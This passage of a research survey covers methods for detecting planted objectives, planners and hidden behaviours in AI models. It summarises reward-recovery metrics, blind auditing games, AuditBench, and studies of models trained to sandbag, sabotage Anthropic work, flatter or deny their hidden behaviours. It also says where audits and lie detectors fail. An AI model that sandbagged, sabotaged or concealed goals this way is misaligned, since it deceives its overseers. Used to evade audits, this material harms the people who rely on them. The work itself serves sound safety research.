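| Action probabilities of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The value of every action in every state | S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |

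The second and fourth rows assume a known formula for the noise. The frequency of mistakes can then show how much better one option is than another, while perfect choices show only which is better.

In the corridor, a detector that has only the agent's moves has no basis for preferring "green" to "mostly green, partly the exit". Suppose green is worth 1 and the exit is worth 0.5. An agent beside the exit could take 0.5 at once, but walking to green is worth 0.81, so its best move is still toward green. Any exit reward between −1 and 0.81 gives the same best moves on all twelve inputs.

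Access to the internals could settle this, because the backwards planner stores a score for entering each cell. In the test layout, the exit's score would be 0.5 under the mixed objective and 0 under the planted one. Reading the scores moves the detector from the first row of the table to the third, provided that the network uses them to choose its moves. A probe that computes scores from green's position would not qualify.

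A detector that examines the internals could also learn how the network turns rewards into moves. The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* explains that any method for inferring a reward from behaviour has to assume a model of how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. For example, a method that assumes perfect planning might infer that the green planner that looks only two steps ahead assigns no reward to green in cell 4. A method that used the planner's actual depth could avoid this mistake.

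The discount rule also matters, because behaviour is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy for agents that don't discount by a constant factor per step, as Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. A planted planner with a non-exponential discount rule would be a good test of whether access to the weights helps.

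Even perfect knowledge of action values may not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the movement rules change, the recovered reward can be essentially arbitrary. If the new corridor allowed a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, a reward of 100 for that jump would fit all the old evidence. The experimenter can reduce this problem by asking for the reward as a function of the colour of the tile entered, so that jumping onto a tile earns the same reward as walking onto it.

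### Scoring by regret

Another way to score a recovered objective is to see what happens if someone acts on it:

1. Turn the detector's answer into a reward function.
2. Choose new environments, including some where plausible objectives conflict.
3. Find the best policy $\hat\pi$ for the recovered reward.
4. Measure how much of the planted reward it loses.

If $J$ is the expected return under the planted reward, the normalised regret is

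$$\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}.$$

Regret is 0 if the recovered objective leads to the best policy and 1 if it leads to the worst. For an agent that starts in cell 3, "reach cell 1" has a regret of 0 in the test layout and a regret of 1 when green is in cell 5 and the exit is in cell 1.

The mixed objective has a regret of 0 on every corridor input, although its STARC distance from the planted objective is 0.41 in the test layout. The error changes the agent's behavior in a longer corridor of ten cells, with green in cell 1 and the exit in cell 10. Under the mixed objective, an agent in cell 9 can get 0.5 from the exit or about 0.48 from green, so it takes the exit. It then gets nothing from the planted reward, for a regret of 1.

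Gleave and colleagues describe two ways regret can mislead. First, the recovered reward may be right, but training may fail to find a good policy for it. In small environments, the experimenter can avoid this by computing the best policy exactly. Second, the recovered reward may be wrong in a way that doesn't show in the chosen environment. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same route when every move succeeded but to different routes when the agent could slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, but a regret test without slipping would have found no difference.

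The policy in step 3 has to be new. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of an inverse reinforcement learning method that trains a policy alongside the reward. In a maze, these policies had average returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the true reward achieved. New policies trained on the same recovered rewards averaged only −27.3 and −30.7. The problem was already visible in the EPIC distances, which were 0.57 and 0.78 with random exploration, while two other methods that produced good policies had distances below 0.07.

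The scoring also needs a rule for ties. If a detector returns a reward of 0 for everything, every policy is optimal under that reward, and the one chosen for scoring could have zero regret by luck. Reporting the regret of the worst tied policy prevents this.

### When two explanations describe the same mechanism

A description of the planner can also differ from the record and still be correct. The record for the backwards planner might describe each inner cell's score as 0.9 times its better neighbour's. A detector might report that the network computes each cell's distance from green and moves to the neighbour nearer green. The two descriptions are equivalent because the score is 0.9 raised to the power of that distance. They also imply the same result in the earlier test, since setting cell 2's score to 0 amounts to making its distance infinite. The description "The network works out which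 side green is on" matches the moves but fails that test, so it is wrong.

Allowing for equivalent descriptions is important because many descriptions can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found 85 perfect circuits in a small network, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

Circuits can differ in larger networks too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word that had appeared earlier in a prompt. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but each kind also worked on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers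 trained six small networks to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

If a detector's circuit differs from the record, the experimenter should run it on other layouts before marking it wrong. The test should keep only the connections the detector selected. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the selected parts, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which made weak circuits look good.

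Sun and Toneva offer a way to compare mechanisms without describing them. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm, Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two share a mechanism, each should be closer about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons, and $s$ counting how often the network's own variant is closer, the score is

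$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Over 100 rounds, a count of 100 gives a score of 1, 150 gives 0.5, and 200 gives 0.

They tested this on six handwritten programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 trained networks for each program. Networks that shared a program scored high. The four programs that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

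For a planted planner, an experimenter could train networks to implement the program the detector reports and compare them with the target. Forwards and backwards planners might then count as partial matches for each other, much as the sorting programs did. But the score depends on knowing which parts are safe to change, and it compares activations only through linear maps. Nobody seems to have tried it on planners, so intervention tests should come first.

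Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, warn that high validation scores alone do not identify a mechanism. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which the scores would identify one, such as the assumption that overwriting activations doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway. In a compiled planner, the experimenter can check that assumption directly because the record lists every pathway.

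### Which score to report

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Can the detector recognise a planner? | Hit rate, and a false alarm rate for each kind of control |
| How far can someone trust an alarm? | Share of correct alarms at several base rates |
| Is the recovered reward right in this environment? | STARC distance, with a shaped copy and the opposite reward for scale |
| Might it be right under other movement rules? | EPIC distance with broad coverage |
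| What would go wrong if someone acted on it? | Worst normalised regret in new environments |
| Did the detector find the mechanism? | Agreement with the planted planner under interventions |

Recovery scores should cover every planted planner, including those the detector missed. If a detector flags 18 of 20 planners and names the right objective for 12, its recovery rate is 67% among the planners it found but 60% overall. Reporting only the 67% would reward a detector for answering only in easy cases. If a detector describes the objective in words, the distances and regret also depend on how someone translates those words into a reward.

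## Blind audits with hidden objectives

Scores like these can mislead if the people running the detector already know the answer. Someone who knows that a network seeks green may keep adjusting a probe until it finds green, or accept "prefers the left end" as close enough. To prevent this, a blind audit has one team plant the objectives and another investigate the networks without knowing what they contain. Guesses are scored by a rule fixed in advance.

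Blinding also forces the investigators to identify the objective themselves. Almost any model behaves oddly in some situations, and it is much easier to recognise the relevant oddity once the objective is known than to pick it out of hundreds beforehand.

### Two games with human investigators

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which a red team trained five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they were able to, and the other three were decoys that performed normally. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to trigger false alarms. The blue team had 160 person-hours to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give both sandbaggers at least 90% and every decoy at most 50%, and a referee had to find its evidence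 clear enough.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is no better than flagging all five. Some methods that the researchers tried after the game looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

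Auditing worked much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor, working from an automated agent's reports, distinguished all three from two harmless controls within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they got lost among thousands of transcripts.

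The harmless models used as controls misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the released model had been the control instead, the agent's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. An audit whose controls misbehave unusually little can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

### AuditBench

Auditing games with human investigators are hard to repeat because the investigators know the answers afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*, which let them run the same audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, growing more excitable as a conversation goes on, and writing reward functions that a model could exploit.

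To plant each behaviour, they trained one set of models to imitate 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models only to imitate evasive answers, and for others they also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

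The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts and hold conversations with the model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Each set of tools got 896 runs, 16 on every model.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
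| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's answer, and user sampling makes the model write the user's message. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The investigator gained almost nothing from these methods when it had to write the prompts itself.

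The scoring is generous, since ten guesses allow for a lot of speculation. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator but requires the final report to name the exact preference, such as "preference for owls". Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the main results measure how often the investigator misses one, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

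### Why internal tools helped only sometimes

Five of the tools used the model's activations. For example, sparse autoencoders break activations down into features with short descriptions, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
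|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents | Penalised confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Penalised confessions | 3.8 points worse |

A likely reason is that the documents repeatedly name the behaviour, while the conversations only show it. Several of the tools also read activations on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so a behaviour that needs a particular context may leave little trace. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that results depend strongly on the training recipe.

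Even when tools that use a model's internals helped, simpler tools often did better. For example, one model had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents, and had learned to evade questions only by imitating evasive answers. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with scaffolded text completion, which needs no internal access.

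Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- The investigator neglected the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.
- The tool distracted it. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of these runs spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.
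- The investigator didn't see what the evidence meant. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

A detector can therefore fail an audit because of its user. To check whether the detector itself is at fault, an experimenter can give its raw output to a judge who knows the hidden objective and ask whether the output contains strong evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test while developing their tools. This test is more lenient than a blind audit because confirming a known answer is easier than finding an unknown one.

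They also found a flaw in their first set of models. In about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, the model wrote the user's next message as part of a reply. Almost all of these transcripts came from models whose training penalised confessions, and the cause was an error in the training data. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. In an audit with unmodified controls, investigators could use a glitch like this to identify the altered models without learning anything about the hidden behaviour.

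### Looking for what training changed

Several later methods compare a suspect model with its original version or with other models. Diff Mining, from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, uses only the models' predictions. For each position in a collection of ordinary web text, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v(x)$ is the score that a model gives to token $v$ as the next token after text $x$. It notes the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often. A model that has trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about football, although "cake" is still far too unlikely to appear in its answers.

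In tests by Kocher and colleagues, this method found more relevant tokens than an earlier method that compares activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the planted topic. An AI investigator also did better with the resulting list of tokens. In a model with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. But the method uses only outputs, so it can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table that produces the same output numbers.

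Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model's activations with those of a panel of four others. They learn a dictionary of features that the panel shares and use it to reconstruct the new model's activations. A second dictionary describes the remainder, $h - \hat{h}$, where $h$ is the new model's activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. They planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models. The planted objective ranked first among the remainder's features in all six runs. Intervening on these features removed the planted behaviour completely, and matched controls did not change. Two standard methods failed to rank the planted objective first on Mistral.

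That result is impressive, but the same researchers planted the objectives and looked for them, so the audit was not blind. Besides planted objectives, the leftover features include anything else that the panel lacks. For example, a Qwen model with nothing planted in it had a group of leftover features about political framing, such as justifications for emergency powers. A leftover feature is therefore worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that someone planted an objective.

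Limited-parameter finetuning, the method that Kane and colleagues tested on their models and controls, works by further training. The investigator trains a small random share of the model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. If $e_p$ is how strongly the behaviour shows after training a share $p$ of the weights, the score is

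$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

which compares the result with training all of them. A Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code scored 0.64 for that behaviour with 5% of the weights. It scored 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had been able to trigger.

When 5% of the weights were trained, the method separated all five planted models from their controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do. It also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the preregistered check from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviours but did not match them. The share of weights has to be right, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many also teaches the control the behaviour. The investigator also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, so the method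 is better for checking a guess than for producing one. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What internal access adds

An investigator with a tool for examining a model's internals may succeed just by asking the model good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to use a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. The rule depended on one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and others learned no explanation.

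Every investigator saw the same ten examples of a model's answers. Some also got the output of one tool on those examples. Each investigator wrote a rule, and another language model used that rule to predict the answers on 90 new inputs.

| Model's explanations | Ten examples only | With the explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
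| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. This method and a simpler gradient method raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions from earlier layers gave no reliable benefit. These tools mostly showed which facts the model represented, not which ones affected its decision. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, but raised accuracy by only another point or two.

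Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Then the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows the rest. This has an awkward consequence for testing planner detectors. If an investigator has seen the corridor planner's move on all twelve inputs, there is nothing left to predict, so $I$ is 0 and no internal tool can improve the score. A tool that could tell the planner from the lookup table would get no credit, so a planner audit has to score the answer about the mechanism directly.

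### False confessions

Asking a model about its objectives is the simplest test, and it also needs a control. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AuditBench's main results, 22 yes-or-no questions. It wrongly confessed on four. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret objective. A version with a planted objective gave the same two answers, so neither question distinguished the two models.

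The unmodified model also confessed to four of AuditBench's behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An investigator who gets a confession from an AuditBench model should therefore check how often the unmodified model makes the same confession.

Cooney and colleagues point out that a model that denies a planted behaviour is lying only if it believes it has the behaviour. They found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of published planted models. They trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Two existing lie detectors that read activations or output probabilities fell to about chance on these models (balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50), and a new probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly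 because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning showed the belief.

### A blind audit for planners

There seems to be no published blind audit of networks with planted planners, so what follows is a proposal for one. The audit would replace the corridor with mazes that have random walls and tiles in four colours.

1. The planting team builds 20 planners, each of which seeks one colour. For each planner, it also builds a control that makes the same moves in every maze of the audit by looking them up. Some controls should contain decoys, such as a map of distances to each tile that the network computes but never uses.
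2. The referee checks every network against its record with interventions. The referee also checks that nothing trivial, such as the number of zero weights, separates planners from controls.
3. For each of the 20 pairs, the referee flips a coin to decide which network enters the audit. The moves then contain no information about whether a network plans.
4. In the mazes that the investigators receive, the planted colour always shares a square with one other colour. From the moves alone, they can narrow the goal down to two colours but not to one.
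5. For each network, the investigators say whether it compares possible futures, and separately which colour it seeks if it does. They have to answer the second question even if they think that the network has no planner. They get one guess, because with four colours, ten guesses would always succeed.
6. Before anyone opens a network, the referee publishes the scoring rule, the accepted wordings and the limits on time and computing power.

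The colour question counts only for networks that contain a planner. For the planner question, a reasonable pass mark is 15 correct answers out of 20, which someone guessing at random would reach about 2% of the time. If AI agents investigate, the referee should combine their runs on each network into a single answer before applying the pass mark, so that 16 runs on one network count as one result.

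Investigators' access also has to stay fixed. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. The referee could use three separate groups of investigators, each with the same time and number of network runs. One group would see only moves, another would also see activations, and the third could read and edit the weights. The differences between their scores would show how much each kind of access adds. A practice round with easier networks, like the one Taylor and colleagues held, would help catch leaks between the teams.

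The group that sees only moves also serves as a check on the whole audit. It should get about 10 of the 20 planner questions right. If it does much better, information about the answers has probably leaked, and the referee should find the leak before trusting the other groups' scores.

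## How far clean planted optimizers represent trained ones

A detector could classify every corridor network correctly and still miss a planner that a network learned in ordinary training. The corridor planners are tidier than most trained networks, which may make them easier to find for reasons unrelated to planning.

### Ways a planted planner can be too easy

Tracr gives every variable its own subspace, so a probe for one score picks up nothing from the others. Trained networks may use superposition instead, which means that they represent more features than they have dimensions, and the features' directions have to overlap. Suppose a network stores the scores for left and right, $L$ and $R$, along two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $c$. Reading each score along its own direction gives $L + cR$ and $R + cL$, and the difference between them is

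$$(L + cR) - (R + cL) = (1-c)(L-R).$$

In cell 3 of the test layout, the true difference between the left and right scores is 0.171. With $c = 0.5$, the readings differ by only 0.086, and an edit that adds 0.3 to the right score also adds 0.15 to the reading for left. A well-trained probe can undo the overlap between two scores, but in general it can't separate more variables than there are dimensions. Planting variables in separate subspaces therefore makes probes and edits look more effective than they would be if the variables overlapped. The size of this effect for planners is unclear, because trained planners can also keep variables fairly separate. In the Sokoban network, single channels hold much of the plan, although 29 of the 59 path channels combine several directions.

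The compiled planner also keeps its whole objective in one small table. This makes retargeting and weight comparison look more effective than they are, since a single edit redirects the network. Trained agents seem to store their objectives less simply. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied seemed to have at least two goals, and it represented the cheese's location in more places than the 11 channels they found.

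Testing a detector on a planted textbook algorithm could overestimate or underestimate how well it works on trained networks. People who design detectors for planners probably have something like value iteration in mind, which makes a network that runs value iteration easy to detect. But the Sokoban network extends paths from both ends and compares moves square by square, without adding up the value of a plan. A detector built to find that pattern might not recognise value iteration.

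### Traces of the planting

Training a hidden aim into a language model can leave a trace that reveals it. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, describe how Slocum trained models on synthetic documents to believe false facts, hoping to use the models to test audits. The models brought up these facts in only loosely related situations, which made the audits too easy.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models with planted facts or behaviours and ran each one, along with its original version, on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

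$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big].$$

They then translated these averages into words, and also added the averages to the tuned model's activations to see what it would write. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, though it could send 50 prompts.

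The trace probably comes from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict the texts better by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, the three models they tested got worse at predicting their training texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

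A trace like this reveals the topic of the training data but not the network's objective. An experimenter who trains a language model to seek green tiles should therefore train a control model on the same amount of text about green tiles, without teaching it to seek them. If a detector reports "seeks green" for both models, it is responding to the trace rather than to an objective.

Planted models can also leak content from their training documents in their answers. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of the AuditBench completions that mentioned the fictional AI system from those documents. In 41% of them, the prompt had nothing to do with AI, and about half of those also stated the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Another research team commented that it had built an audit tool around such leaks, which looks for completions that the planted model rates as much more probable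 than a reference model does. An auditor using the tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average. The tool would presumably do much worse on a model that was never trained on documents about its own aim.

Planted behaviour may also be easier to remove. "Password-locked" models perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. One of the researchers behind them, commenting on Cloud and Slocum's post, said that a lock added by fine-tuning was more fragile than one trained in from the start. The commenter guessed that recovering the hidden ability would take 2 to 10 times as many examples as the team's published results suggest. This matters for detectors that work by further training.

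These biases mostly make detectors look better than they are. But Cloud and Slocum note that a model that really schemed against its developers might think about scheming even when it was irrelevant, in which case a strong trace would be realistic.

### Same behaviour, different construction

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues published the best measurement so far of how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters each, using the three harmless quirks described earlier, and distilled another 96 from models that already had the quirks. Each quirk appeared at similar rates across its versions. In one set of models, the rates were close to 31% for the false baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 80% for submarines.

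They then tried several detectors, including activation oracles. The oracles received activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an AI investigator that hadn't been told the quirk tried to identify it from their answers. The oracles could also compare each model with its version before quirk training.

| Models | Quirk recovered |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Trained, with the quirk data integrated into post-training | 10.8% |
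| All models distilled from trained ones | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models with later preference training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from models with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

The integrated models are probably the most realistic. To make them, the researchers changed or added less than 2.5% of a dataset of about 378,000 preference examples and reran the stage of the original training that used it. Distillation produces similarly difficult cases with much less computation, but a distilled model learns only from its teacher's answers, so it may not pick up traces of the odd texts that the teacher was trained on.

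Diluting the planted data is a less reliable way to make the test harder. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones made the trace much weaker, although it also weakened one model's belief in the planted facts. When Szablewski and colleagues added equal amounts of unrelated data, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

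The gap is unlikely to be an accident of training, because changing the order of the data made little difference in a test on the baking quirk. The gap does depend on having an earlier version of the model as a reference. Without one, the oracles scored about the same on the Italian food quirk for every training method. Many real models have no obvious reference, so the higher scores may be optimistic for them.

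The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% is good evidence that a detector's score can change by a factor of two or more when the behaviour stays the same and only the construction changes. It is not an estimate of how much worse a planner detector would do on ordinary networks, because the models were small, the quirks were harmless, and none of the models had a planted planner.

### Does training select for search?

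How well a clean planner represents trained networks also depends on what training tends to produce. Some researchers expect compact search procedures that contain an objective. Others expect a large collection of heuristics, each tied to certain situations, with no single objective.

The main argument for search is compression. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours search. A related argument is that an algorithm needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find it. If a search procedure fixed 100 bits of a network's parameters and an equally good set of heuristics fixed 110, about 1,000 times as many networks would contain the search procedure.

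*Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the compression argument and adds that planning tasks benefit from internal search anyway. *Deep Learning for Physicists* extends the same reasoning to models trained to predict the next word. These are arguments about what training should favour, without measurements of what it finds.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that training would find a search procedure, even a compact one. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may not improve performance until a large part of it is in place.

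The Alignment Forum essay *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues against the compression argument on the grounds that a program's length doesn't indicate how long it takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but it is extremely slow. Gradient descent looks for the best network within a fixed amount of computation, for instance 50 sequential steps with limited memory. Every candidate that a network evaluates uses some of that computation, which might be better used for good heuristics. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes, where search may well work better.

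Some of the best evidence for heuristics comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later layers were enough for correct answers, and the researchers could classify 91% of these neurons as simple heuristics. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Many such weak effects combine to produce the answer, 158. This mechanism already explained most of the model's arithmetic early in training, so it had not replaced a cleaner algorithm learned earlier.

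The result is striking because short general procedures for addition and subtraction exist, and the models didn't use them. But the models had to answer in a single token, where a fixed computation budget matters most, and arithmetic involves no goals or possible futures. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network many times, so it can search in its text even if no single run contains a search.

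The clearest evidence for learned search comes from the Sokoban network, which keeps several routes active and selects among them. Both sides could have predicted this, because the levels vary a lot and have few shortcuts, and the network has a memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to help. The look-ahead in Leela's chess network is an intermediate case, because it seems to reuse a mechanism but depends heavily on which squares the moves involve. How well clean planners represent trained networks probably depends on the task and the architecture. They may be reasonable stand-ins for recurrent networks that solve puzzles, but poor ones for a single forward pass of a language model.

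Part of the dispute is over what "search" means. The essay counts a process as search only if it evaluates several candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, whom the essay quotes arguing for search, uses the word for any general method of solving problems, which may evaluate very few candidates. A detector designed for the narrower meaning could miss a network that fits only the broader one, so researchers who plant a planner should record which meaning they are using.

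Both sides' views of objectives could also be partly right. A network could store a short rule that picks a goal to suit the situation, and then search for a way to reach that goal. For example, an agent might seek green in mazes with walls and the exit in open rooms. A detector that returned only "green" or only "the exit" as the agent's goal would be wrong in one of the two settings.

### Planted cases as a minimum bar

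A common reply to all these worries is that detectors should at least work on clean networks. Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as a similar minimum requirement for interpretability methods. A detector that can't find a planner in a clean network is unlikely to find one in a messy network, but success on the clean network is only weak evidence that it would work on a messy one.

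Suppose, for illustration, that a new detector has a 30% chance of working on trained networks. Suppose also that detectors that work on trained networks pass the clean test 95% of the time, and those that don't pass it 60% of the time. A pass then raises the new detector's chance of working on trained networks from 30% to only about 40%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%.

The argument depends mostly on the 95% figure, which assumes that clean networks are easier for every detector. Suppose a detector looks for many weak signals that spread across channels and suppress each other, as in the Sokoban network. The compiled corridor planner has one score per cell and a lookup table, so it has no such signals. If working detectors of this kind pass the clean test only 60% of the time, the same rate as detectors that don't work, a failure leaves the chance that the detector works at 30%. Other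 methods may also fail on clean networks, since one that follows gradients may get no signal from lookup tables, and one tuned to the activations of trained networks may not work on a stream that is mostly zeros.

Szablewski and colleagues provide some evidence that how hard a network is to inspect depends on the detector. Integrated training usually made a quirk harder to recover, but not when the quirk was Italian food and the detector was the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and the base model. If difficulty depends this much on the detector, we can't assume that a compiled planner is the easiest case for every detector.

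A weaker form of the minimum bar still seems right. Before the test, the detector's developers should say which kinds of planner it ought to find and why. A detector for distributed search can skip the clean corridor planner, but it must then find a distributed planner whose workings are known. Otherwise, developers could explain away any failure by calling the test network too clean.

### More representative tests

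Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every detector on models made in several ways, including distillation, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour. For planners, an experimenter could compile the corridor planner, train a copy of it with swap tests as *InterpBench* does, and distil it into a network with a different architecture. The distilled network needs extra checks because distillation copies only outputs, so the network might learn the planner's moves as a simple rule instead of planning. In that case, it belongs among the controls.

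The experimenter can also start from a clean planner and make it harder in steps.

| Property | Clean version | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Separate subspaces | Compression into fewer and fewer dimensions |
| Place of the objective | One table | Copies in two, four or eight places, all of which affect the move |
| Objective | Green everywhere | Green in some layouts, the exit in others |
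| Algorithm | Full value iteration | A short search that ends in learned estimates |

Changing one property at a time shows where a detector fails and why. A detector that finds the planner at 44 dimensions but not at 30 depends on separate subspaces. One that fails on the clean version but succeeds on the compressed one was probably a bad match for the clean case. Lindner and colleagues designed their compression partly to let researchers force different amounts of superposition. The experimenter must recheck the record after each compression.

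A test case can be harder without the planted behaviour being stronger. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes how severe a planted behaviour is from how realistic it is. Severe cases are useful for testing whether a countermeasure works, because they come close to the worst case. But a behaviour that appears everywhere is also the easiest to detect.

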